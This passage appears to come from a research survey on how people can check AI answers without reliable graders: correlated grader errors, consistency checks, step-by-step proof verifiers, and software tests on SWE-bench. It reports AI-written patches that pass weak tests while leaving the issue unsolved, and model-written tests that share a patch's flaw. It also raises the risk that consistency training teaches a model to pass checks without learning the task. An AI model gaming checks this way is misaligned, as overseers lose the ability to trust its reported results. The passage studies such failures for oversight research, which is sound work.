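A grader may also share a mistake because it can't solve the problem either. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model which can't tell whether an answer is right may be equally unable to judge the reasoning behind it.

However, finding a mistake can be easier than solving the problem. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models computer-generated student solutions to problems about trusses (frameworks of bars, as in some bridges). The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems themselves, yet each caught at least 90.4% of the planted errors. These were all sign errors in otherwise correct work, so every flawed solution contained a false statement.

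The same models did worse when a student insisted that correct work was wrong. Even on problems they had solved themselves, they rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model.

### What different graders add

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how far six reviewing set-ups caught the same astrophysics errors. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, r was 0.27. Their miss rates differ, so the formula becomes

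P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Skepthical missed 29.4% of the errors, and the other grader missed 39.0%. Given the correlation between their misses, both would miss 17.5% of the errors, compared with 11.5% if their misses were independent. Together they would therefore catch 82.5%, compared with 70.6% for Skepthical alone. For citations and numerical errors, the correlation was only about 0.04, so their misses were almost independent.

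Running the same model again adds much less. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeats caught no additional errors. Taking the median of five scores from o3 reduced its average distance from the experts' scores only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93 points. Repetition evens out random errors, but if o3 misreads a question the same way every time, the median score will still reflect that misreading.

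Pooling different systems raised the number of errors caught in Litvak's test from 71 to 93, although it would also have combined their false alarms. The systems still tended to miss the same errors. Seven in 100 errors escaped all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking, but fewer than one in 6,000 would have if the systems had missed errors independently.

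## Consistency checks that expose a substituted problem

An overseer without a reliable grader can still find some errors by asking a model several related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. If a model puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%, it should put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it gives 40%, the overseer knows before the first match that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

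Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to test programs when the correct output is unknown or impractical to obtain.

The choice of related questions matters because, as in the leap-year example, a stable wrong rule passes invariance checks such as rewording but fails a sensitivity check that changes a condition the rule ignores.

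### The disease test

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it (the test's sensitivity), but also gives a positive result for 9% of the people who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease?

Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 891 test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 90/(90 + 891), or 9.2%.

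The tempting answer, 90%, correctly answers the different question of how likely someone with the disease is to test positive. Even physicians sometimes make this mistake, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates, such as the 1% here, about as often as people did. The best current models should have no trouble with such a well-known problem, but it is a convenient example because the right answer is easy to calculate.

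The table shows what happens if a model always reports the test's sensitivity.

| What the tester does | Right answer | Model's answer | Does this expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the question | 9.2% | 90% | No |
| Asks for the chance of not having the disease | 90.8% | 10% | No, because 90% and 10% add up to 100% |
| Raises the prevalence from 1% to 10% | 52.6% | 90% | Yes |
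| Lowers the false positive rate from 9% to 1% | 47.6% | 90% | Yes |
| Lowers the sensitivity from 90% to 60% | 6.3% | 60% | No, because the answer falls, as it should |
| Lowers the prevalence to zero | 0% | 90% | Yes |

The tester doesn't need to know the right answers. When changing the prevalence, for example, they only need to know that a person who tests positive is more likely to have the disease if the disease is more common. But changing the sensitivity doesn't expose the error, because sensitivity is the one number the faulty rule uses. A tester who doesn't know the faulty rule should therefore change every condition.

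### Repeating and rewording the question

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question many times. Self-consistency voting does this and takes the most common answer as the final one. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 17.9 percentage points when researchers introduced it. The gain can be much smaller. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting added about 2 points out of 100 in a competition where small models solved linguistics puzzles.

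Voting helps when a model's wrong answers are scattered and its right answers agree. If the model follows a stable wrong rule, more samples only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models. The paper also tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign. Given one right and one wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B to science questions, the detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 88% of the time if the error varied between samples, but only 46% of the time if the model always repeated it, compared with 50% for guessing.

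Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the models otherwise the same. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The chance also rose on all four other benchmarks. This fits LeGris and colleagues' finding that stronger models make more systematic errors. Reasoning was still worthwhile, because it cut the average share of problems on which a model got fewer than half of its attempts right from 37% to 14%.

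Agreement between samples can also hide real uncertainty. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had 12 models each make a set of clinical decisions ten times. Eleven made the same decision all ten times in at least half of the cases. Physicians typically split by as much as 72–28 on these cases.

Rewording a question reveals more than repeating it. *FormInv* (2026) gave nine models the same theorems in different wordings, with randomness set as low as possible. Their answers barely varied when one wording was repeated, but consistency across wordings ranged from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3.

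Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, used the laws of logic to reword reasoning problems. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which means the same. The six models they tested gave conflicting answers to between 20.8% and 29.4% of 3,091 pairs of problems, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also knew the correct answers, so their figures show how many errors the check missed. GPT-5.2 answered the original problem incorrectly in 26.7% of the pairs. It gave the same wrong answer to the reworded problem in 16.4% of all pairs, and a different answer in 10.3%. Rewording a problem once therefore exposed only 38% of the wrong answers. In 62% of the conflicts, the original answer was right and the answer to the reworded problem was wrong.

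Some rewordings can stop a model from applying a wrong rule that it otherwise applies consistently. *CogBias* cites evidence that both people and language models neglect base rates less when a problem gives numbers of people instead of percentages. With the disease test, a model that reads about 90 sick people and 891 healthy people with positive results may simply use those counts. Testers should therefore try changing how a problem presents its information, as well as its wording.

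### Laws that connect several answers

Asking for the chance of not having the disease didn't expose the error, but other laws of probability do. By the law of total probability,

P(disease) = P(disease | positive) · P(positive) + P(disease | negative) · P(negative).

In the example, 981 of 10,000 people test positive, so P(positive) is 9.81%. If the model's 90% were right, the first term alone would be 0.9 × 9.81%, or 8.8%, which is impossible because only 1% of people have the disease. For 90% to satisfy the law, at most 1.1% of people could test positive, which contradicts the 9% false positive rate.

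Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about the future whose answers nobody could yet know. They rated each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event does and does not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
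| Rewording | The same event gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some forecasts move only one way over time, as sporting records do | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved greatly on every check except Bayes' rule, but the failure rates are not directly comparable because the checks have different thresholds for a strong violation. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of more than 4 percentage points counts as strong, while negation requires a discrepancy of more than 20 points. Even so, the Bayes check is well suited to finding this kind of error. For the disease test, the two products are 8.8% and 0.9%, which gives a score of 0.28, a strong violation, although the same model would get a perfect score on negation.

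Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. People can't reliably judge its evaluation of a difficult position, but they know that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A deliberate search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as picking positions at random.

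Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten laws, including the law of total probability. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader who bets against both is sure to profit. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the total-probability check on 47% of one set of questions and 45% of another.

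They then compared consistency with accuracy, using events that had already happened. Forecasters that did worse on one check of conditional probabilities also tended to make less accurate forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. Part of this correlation arises because better models do better at both. For the total-probability check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. A check can therefore expose a particular wrong rule and still be a poor measure of a model's overall accuracy.

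Bayes' rule can also test judgements when the question supplies no numbers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates who is the doctor, then estimates again after learning that one of them recently performed surgery. It also estimates how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. These figures and its first estimate determine what the updated estimate should be.

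Explanations can also be checked for consistency. At the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, contestants had to infer the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples, and members of the official jury also graded AI solutions. Sánchez and colleagues report that the models sometimes gave contradictory analyses in different parts of one problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash did this in a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. In earlier parts, it wrote that the language forms words for objects by doubling colour words. When asked directly in a later part where the colour words come from, it correctly answered that the language forms some by doubling and others by comparison. A reader could have seen this conflict without the official solution. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation of each part, which probably made contradictions more likely but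 also made them visible.

### Changed conditions and extreme cases

A sensitivity check is fair only if the change it makes to the problem must also change the correct answer. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows what happens when that condition isn't met. The paper studies programs that AI systems write to solve planning problems, such as finding the cheapest way to make deliveries with a limited number of trucks. Such a program may run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, for instance because it leaves out one of the limits.

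An earlier method tested for this by cutting a limit almost to zero and flagging the program if its result changed by less than 5%. When Li and Hai rebuilt that method, it flagged 54.9% of correct programs. A correct program can be flagged because the limit may not affect its result. For example, if the cheapest plan uses no overtime, cutting the overtime limit makes no difference.

Li and Hai instead test only for results that any correct program must produce. Raising a limit can never make the best plan worse. If costs arise only from meeting requirements, removing all the requirements should bring the cost to zero. And if a limit falls so low that no plan can meet the requirements, a correct program must report no solution, but a program that left out the limit will still produce a plan.

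These tests flagged none of 326 correct programs and caught 56.1% of the planted errors of the main kinds in Li and Hai's study. They also caught 40.4% of the planted errors that left the final result unchanged, which comparing the result with a correct one could never reveal. But tests that change one number at a time miss some errors. For example, if a program treats a number of minutes as hours, its result still moves in the right direction when that number changes.

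Even where people disagree about the right answer, it can be clear which way the answer should move when the facts change. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one.

Extreme cases can catch rules whose answers change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose a model solves the disease problem by dividing the true positives by the false positives. It gets 90/891, or 10.1%, which is close to the right answer and changes in the right direction when any of the three numbers in the question changes. But at a prevalence of 10%, the same rule gives 900/810, or 111%, which can't be a probability.

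### Finding the question that the answer fits

An overseer can also work backwards from an answer to the question it would fit. In the disease example, 90% is exactly the share of sick people who test positive. It would also be the right answer to the original question if about 47% of people had the disease. Either comparison shows that the model ignored how rare the disease is, so this check can identify the substituted problem as well as reveal an error.

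*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations that testers can check. Most require the answer to stay the same, but a few use the model's answer to build a new question, such as a yes-or-no question about the same fact. A model that is consistently wrong about the fact will probably confirm its own answer. It may work better to show a second model the solution without the question, ask what problem the solution solves, and compare the reply with the original question. Back-translation of formal mathematical statements into ordinary language relies on a similar comparison. The second model needs to see the working, because a bare number such as 90% could answer many questions.

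### A procedure for testing an answer

These checks suggest a practical way to look for a dropped condition:

1. List the conditions in the question, including any that it leaves unstated.
2. For each condition, write a version of the question in which a change to that condition must change the answer. Note the direction of the change if it is known.
3. Write at least one version with a change that shouldn't matter, to measure how much the answers vary anyway.
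4. Ask each version in a separate conversation, without mentioning the change.
5. Flag any condition whose change moves the answer in the wrong direction, or no further than the irrelevant change did.

The fourth step matters because a hint can hide the error. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave models mathematics problems that had no valid solution. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them, noticed the fault in 33% of the problems without a hint and in 96% when the prompt hinted that the problem was faulty.

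For numerical answers, the tester must also decide how large a change is enough. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026), which tests models of access to public transport, requires the response that should be stronger to be at least three times as large as the other. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores the two kinds of check separately, measuring how much a model's rating of an image caption changes after rewording and how often the rating falls when an edit makes the caption false.

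With k conditions, j irrelevant changes and m repeats of each question, the procedure takes (1 + k + j) · m queries. For the disease test, three conditions, one irrelevant change and five repeats make 25 queries. Li and Hai's tests take even less computation, at about 25 runs of a solver and 14 milliseconds per program. But if the original task is a research proof that takes a model hours, each altered version may take just as long. Some faulty rules fail only when two conditions change together, and with ten conditions there are 45 pairs to test.

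The greater difficulty is often knowing that the answer should change, which takes some knowledge, though less than finding the answer. A physician who mistakes a test's sensitivity for the chance of disease would see no reason to change the prevalence. In mathematics, a tester might remove a condition from a theorem and see whether the model still "proves" it, but this exposes an error only if the theorem is false without the condition. The mathematicians who set First Proof's question about polynomials with real roots knew that their inequality was false without the condition, but someone with a new problem may not know whether the same is true of theirs.

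Models cannot yet reliably replace that knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make a small, medically plausible change to a clinical case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but too weak to alter the correct decision. A tester who relied on such questions would wrongly conclude that a model had ignored a condition when it had correctly kept its answer.

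Li and Hai had a similar difficulty when a language model had to label the role of each number in a planning problem, such as a limit or a cost. They examined 155 flagged programs that had produced the right final value. Only about a quarter of the flags identified real faults, and most of the others came from mislabelled roles. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the labels are right.

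### Consistent errors and false alarms

A model can pass many consistency checks even if its answers contain no information. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the rewording, negation and total-probability checks.

Improving consistency doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to satisfy particular consistency laws. It became more consistent on those laws, but its accuracy and its consistency on other laws didn't reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of consistency under negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations under rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

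Training a model to be consistent could make a substituted problem harder to detect. If developers reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, they will reinforce a wrong rule whenever that rule produces the most common answer. Repeated sampling is then less likely to expose the error. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having another AI system search for checks that the model is likely to fail. Both would make it harder for the model to learn to pass the checks without learning the task, though training would still not remove a wrong rule that satisfies all the available checks.

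Consistency checks can also raise false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models, and 18% of them flagged a failure. When they inspected 937 of the flagged failures, only about 60% were real. A common cause of false alarms is a rewording that changes the meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle" in "My car has four wheels." The new sentence no longer implies that the speaker owns a car, so a model is right to change its answer.

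Rewording a problem by the laws of logic avoids many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues found only five among 360 reported failures. The true number may be higher, because GPT-5.4 screened the cases first and people checked only the 54 it flagged as doubtful.

Small inconsistencies can be real but harmless. Rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, over 200 times as often as it changed by more than 0.5. A tester who flagged every small change would have to search thousands of trivial cases to find the serious ones.

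Even when a consistency check correctly flags an error, the overseer still has to decide which answer to trust. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore separately counts the correct answers a method loses and the wrong answers it fixes. Choosing between sampled answers can't help when none of them is right. In the disease example, a model that answers 90% at both 1% and 10% prevalence is wrong both times, so the overseer has to find the answer another way.

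## Verifiers that check the solution

A verifier evaluates a single solution, whereas a consistency check compares several answers. Different kinds of verifier check different things, so they miss different errors.

| Kind of verifier | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checker | The model's final answer and a reference answer | Match or no match | Right answers reached by a wrong method; problems with no known answer |
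| Step-by-step verifier | The question and a solution divided into steps | A score for each step, or the number of a wrong one | Missing steps and unstated conditions |
| Verifier that sees only the finished solution | The question and the solution, without the reasoning that produced it | Approval or a list of faults | Mistakes that the verifier shares with the model that wrote the solution |
| Software tests | A program, and inputs with expected results | Pass or fail on each test | Behaviour that no test covers |

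Checking only the final answer takes little compute, and a persuasive argument can't affect the result. But this method requires a known correct answer, which rules it out for most research. It also can't judge a proof, where the argument itself needs checking. Verifiers that read the solution can work without a reference answer, but they make more mistakes.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

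The chance that a solution accepted by a verifier is right depends on what share of the candidate solutions were right. Suppose 10% of candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 95 of the 185 accepted solutions, or 51%, are right.

Now suppose that many of the wrong solutions correctly solve a nearby problem, so the verifier accepts 40% of all wrong solutions. Then 360 wrong solutions pass, and only 21% of accepted solutions are right.

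The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (a / b)

Here a is the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The first verifier multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 9.5, from 1:9 to slightly better than even. For 95% of accepted solutions to be right, the odds would have to reach 19:1, which requires a/b = 171. A verifier that accepts 95% of right solutions could accept only about 0.6% of wrong ones.

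A better solver also helps a lot. If 60% of the candidates are right, the solutions that the same two verifiers accept are right 93% and 78% of the time.

When only 10% of the candidate solutions are right, requiring two approvals from the first verifier instead of one raises the share of accepted solutions that are right from 51% to 91%, if its mistakes are independent between runs. If the second verifier accepts the same wrong solutions both times, the share falls from 21% to 20%, because the extra run rejects a few more right solutions but no more wrong ones.

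### Scoring each step

A step-by-step verifier can turn its verdicts on the steps into a score for the whole solution. In the version that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes, it estimates the probability v that each step is correct, assuming that all the earlier steps are, and multiplies:

V = v₁ · v₂ · … · v_T

Twenty steps at 0.99 each multiply to a score of 82%. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 17%, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. But a hundred steps at 0.99 give only 37%, so a careful, detailed proof can score below a short one that skips the difficult part. Developers who train a model on such a score would need to correct for length.

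Other verifiers identify a wrong step. The one in *OPV* (2025) returns that step's number, or −1 if it finds no error. Its instructions are to consider the entire solution, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake, and they warn that errors can occur where a theorem or condition is used without being stated.

Checking steps seems to be easier than writing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The share of steps that each model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a modest achievement, because the two shares would be equal for a verifier that approved every step.

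Verifiers are particularly bad at finding omissions, as they were in Litvak's test of AI reviewers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether AI models could find planted errors in chains of reasoning about images. In repeated tests, the models identified contradictions in 100% of attempts and invented details in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. If each attempt had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would find about 81% of the omissions at least once. The models found only 42%, so they kept missing most of the omissions they had missed once.

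### Hiding the reasoning from the verifier

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, has three parts. A generator writes a solution, a verifier reviews it in ordinary language, and a reviser corrects the faults. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or they reach a limit on attempts. All three use the same model, a version of Gemini Deep Think.

A model normally produces long private reasoning before its final answer. Feng and colleagues found that, with suitable prompts, a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a solution if it reviewed the final solution without that reasoning. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that reading the long reasoning behind a wrong solution may make the solution look more probable to the model.

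The second explanation fits partial-competence errors well, since someone who has just read an argument for dropping a condition is more likely to accept a solution without it. But Feng and colleagues did not test the explanations against each other. They report that Aletheia beat Deep Think alone at every amount of computing power they tried, with the same underlying model in both. Aletheia also revises its solutions and uses different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning.

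Using one model for every part leaves room for correlated errors. Citations are another weak point. Training the model to search the web greatly reduced citations of invented papers, but the model still misquoted real ones. In one example, it credited a 1976 paper by Galambos with a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. A verifier that only checked that the paper existed would have accepted the citation.

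### The value of not answering

If Aletheia's verifier never approves a solution, Aletheia can report that it has failed. On 30 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, it answered 29 and scored 98.3% on those, or 95.1% overall. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got over 82% of those right.

To illustrate the value of abstaining, suppose that Aletheia answers 60 of 100 exercises of the second kind, 49 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Suppose also that it would get only one in ten of the other 40 right. If it answered all 100, it would have 53 right answers and 47 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are right would fall from 82% to 53%, and a reader would have to check 40 more proofs to get four more solutions. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, its score would fall from 38 to 6.

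Feng and colleagues say that their work with mathematicians was more efficient because Aletheia could report that it had failed to solve a problem. But Aletheia can only hold back solutions that its verifier flags. If the verifier also overlooks the missing condition, Aletheia will submit a solution to the substituted problem as confidently as any other.

### Dividing a proof into self-contained parts

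A long proof is hard to check partly because a reader has to remember exactly what each earlier result established. To address this, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof as modules before anyone checks it. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The modules are written in ordinary mathematical language, which avoids having to translate research mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check.

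A model then checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules this one relies on are correct. Another call to the model collects the reported problems and decides which ones matter. The procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One olympiad solution in the study shows why this helps. An early result established that a certain set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages are far apart in the full proof. The module for the lemma puts the earlier result beside the argument that misuses it, and the verifier caught the error.

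Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with asking the same model to find errors in the original proof. They used three sets of proofs:

- On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the new method found more errors. Even so, roughly 40% escaped after eight runs.
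- On 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, of which 13 were flawed, it found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified, compared with 54% for the simpler approach. About 77% of its complaints matched a referee's, much the same as the 76% for the simpler approach.

The difference on the First Proof solutions is about three errors. The set also contains only solutions that the referees all judged essentially flawless or all judged to need at least major revisions, so it leaves out borderline proofs, where a verifier would be most useful. The results for the research papers are stronger evidence, because there are more of them and the papers' own authors had missed the errors.

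When a model rewrites a vague argument as precise modules, it may repair the argument without saying so, and the verifier then approves a proof that differs from the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any discrepancies. When they removed this comparison, the results got worse, though they were still better than without any rewriting.

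Splitting the work between two agents can also focus the verifier's attention. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes as many possible errors as it can and a second classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. The rationale is that a model that fails to find an error can often correct it once someone points it out. The second agent can dismiss false alarms, but it can't catch errors that the first didn't propose.

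### Making the verifier fill in the gaps

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a verifier that expands each step instead of looking for mistakes in it. For every step, an AI agent must write a more detailed derivation of the same conclusion and list separately what it took from the proof, what it took from outside literature, and what is trivial background. Each outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source.

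A step counts as verified only when the expansion is complete. To call a step flawed, the agent must identify a specific false statement, invalid inference or contradiction, and then recheck the objection. Steps that it can neither complete nor refute stay open, and a proof with an open step fails. The instructions forbid the agent to replace the original inference with a different argument. Without that rule, a capable agent could prove a missing step itself and then accept the proof as if it had contained that step.

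Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first batch, running each approach three times. A verifier got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it located an actual error.

| Approach | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 1.0 |
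| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | 8.0 | 0 |

Sun's method caught every flawed proof, including one by Aletheia that all the other approaches accepted, but it also rejected at least one valid proof. Checking one sentence at a time was just as accurate, with both methods judging 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The evidence for checking proofs in small pieces is therefore stronger than the evidence for Sun's detailed record-keeping.

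The three valid proofs that the method rejected relied on conventions that specialists take for granted. On question 10, for example, the agent noticed that the stated condition on a matrix allows zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. This is correct as written, but the mathematicians were relying on the usual assumption among experts that the diagonal entries are positive.

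Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show that the verifier rarely accepts flawed proofs. Even if it accepted 26% of them, it would have a 5% chance of accepting none of the ten. At that rate, and with 8 in 11 valid proofs accepted, only 24% of accepted proofs would be right in a batch where 10% of candidates are right.

The proofs and the experts' comments on them are also public. Sun discarded runs in which the agent came across First Proof material, but a model may have seen some of it in training. Sun suspects that such exposure explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt asked only for "any flaws or nontrivial gaps".

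### Training on deliberately corrupted steps

Training a step-by-step verifier requires examples of wrong reasoning with the first error marked. Experts can mark real solutions, but this is expensive. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) construct synthetic examples instead.

Each pair of examples starts as a chain of logical deductions that a theorem-proving program has confirmed. An error, such as using a rule in the wrong direction, is then inserted at a chosen step. For most kinds of error, the program checks that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. It also recalculates all the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. Finally, a language model translates both the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary prose, using the same names and setting.

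Recalculating the steps after the error makes these examples more realistic than a correct solution with one wrong line. The later steps are consistent with the error, as they are when a model drops a condition and reasons soundly from there. A verifier trained on these examples can't rely on later contradictions to detect the error.

Chi and Wang tested their trained verifiers by having a small model write eight solutions to each logic problem and a verifier choose one. The average score rose from 0.528 with untrained Llama 3.1 8B as the verifier to 0.591 with the trained version, and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The best rival verifiers, trained on other data, reached 0.575 and 0.610, so most of the gain was possible without corrupted steps. The training transferred only weakly to mathematics, where the Llama verifier's score on a test of finding errors in solutions rose from 4.1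 to 19.2 out of 100.

Chi and Wang also tested larger models on 100 of their manufactured solutions, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the solutions. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 57.5% of the solutions. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is a separate and harder skill. However, much of the gap arises because a verifier must judge every step correctly up to and including the first wrong one. If the first error is in the fifth step and the judgements are independent, these per-step accuracies would lead to finding it in 74% of solutions for Gemini 3.1 and 49% for GPT-5, and both models did better than that.

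The errors planted in Chi and Wang's examples all occur partway through a chain of reasoning that starts from the right facts, so training a verifier on these examples doesn't expose it to solutions that misread the problem at the start.

### Software tests

The most common verifier for programs is a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses tests to check a model's solutions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the model receives a description of an issue and the code as it was before the developers fixed the issue. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass.

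A patch can pass both sets and still do less than the issue requires. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue was a request to change the output of escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, urlize(), reverses that escaping before turning web addresses into links, so it needed a matching change. An AI agent called Trae correctly solved the smaller problem of changing escape() alone. The patch passed because the developers' tests checked only escape(), but urlize() was still written for the old format.

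*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django case, in which the program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test used a password that was already text, and 25 AI-written patches passed it without converting the password.

Both groups searched for such gaps systematically by making small changes to the developers' fix that altered its behavior, then checking whether it still passed the tests. Li, Xu and colleagues found that for 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version passed every test. They wrote new tests to catch these versions, and the success rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues added had a larger effect, rejecting 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (19.8%) and lowering the top agent's score from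 78.8% to 62.2%.

The two results differ so much partly because what counts as correct depends on which tests one adds. New tests can also require details of the developers' fix that the issue never mentioned. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove such tests for 53 of the 500 tasks. The original tests can have the same fault because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one particular change, not to define what every valid solution must do.

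Comparing a patch with the developers' fix doesn't always show whether the patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues discuss an audit of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Of these, 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some new input. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what should happen.

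Tests that a model writes for its own patch may contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, an AI system generated both. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 based on GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The system then used the generated tests to improve its patches, which added 22 passing patches for each model. But the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so well over half of the apparent improvement was false.

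### What maintainers accept

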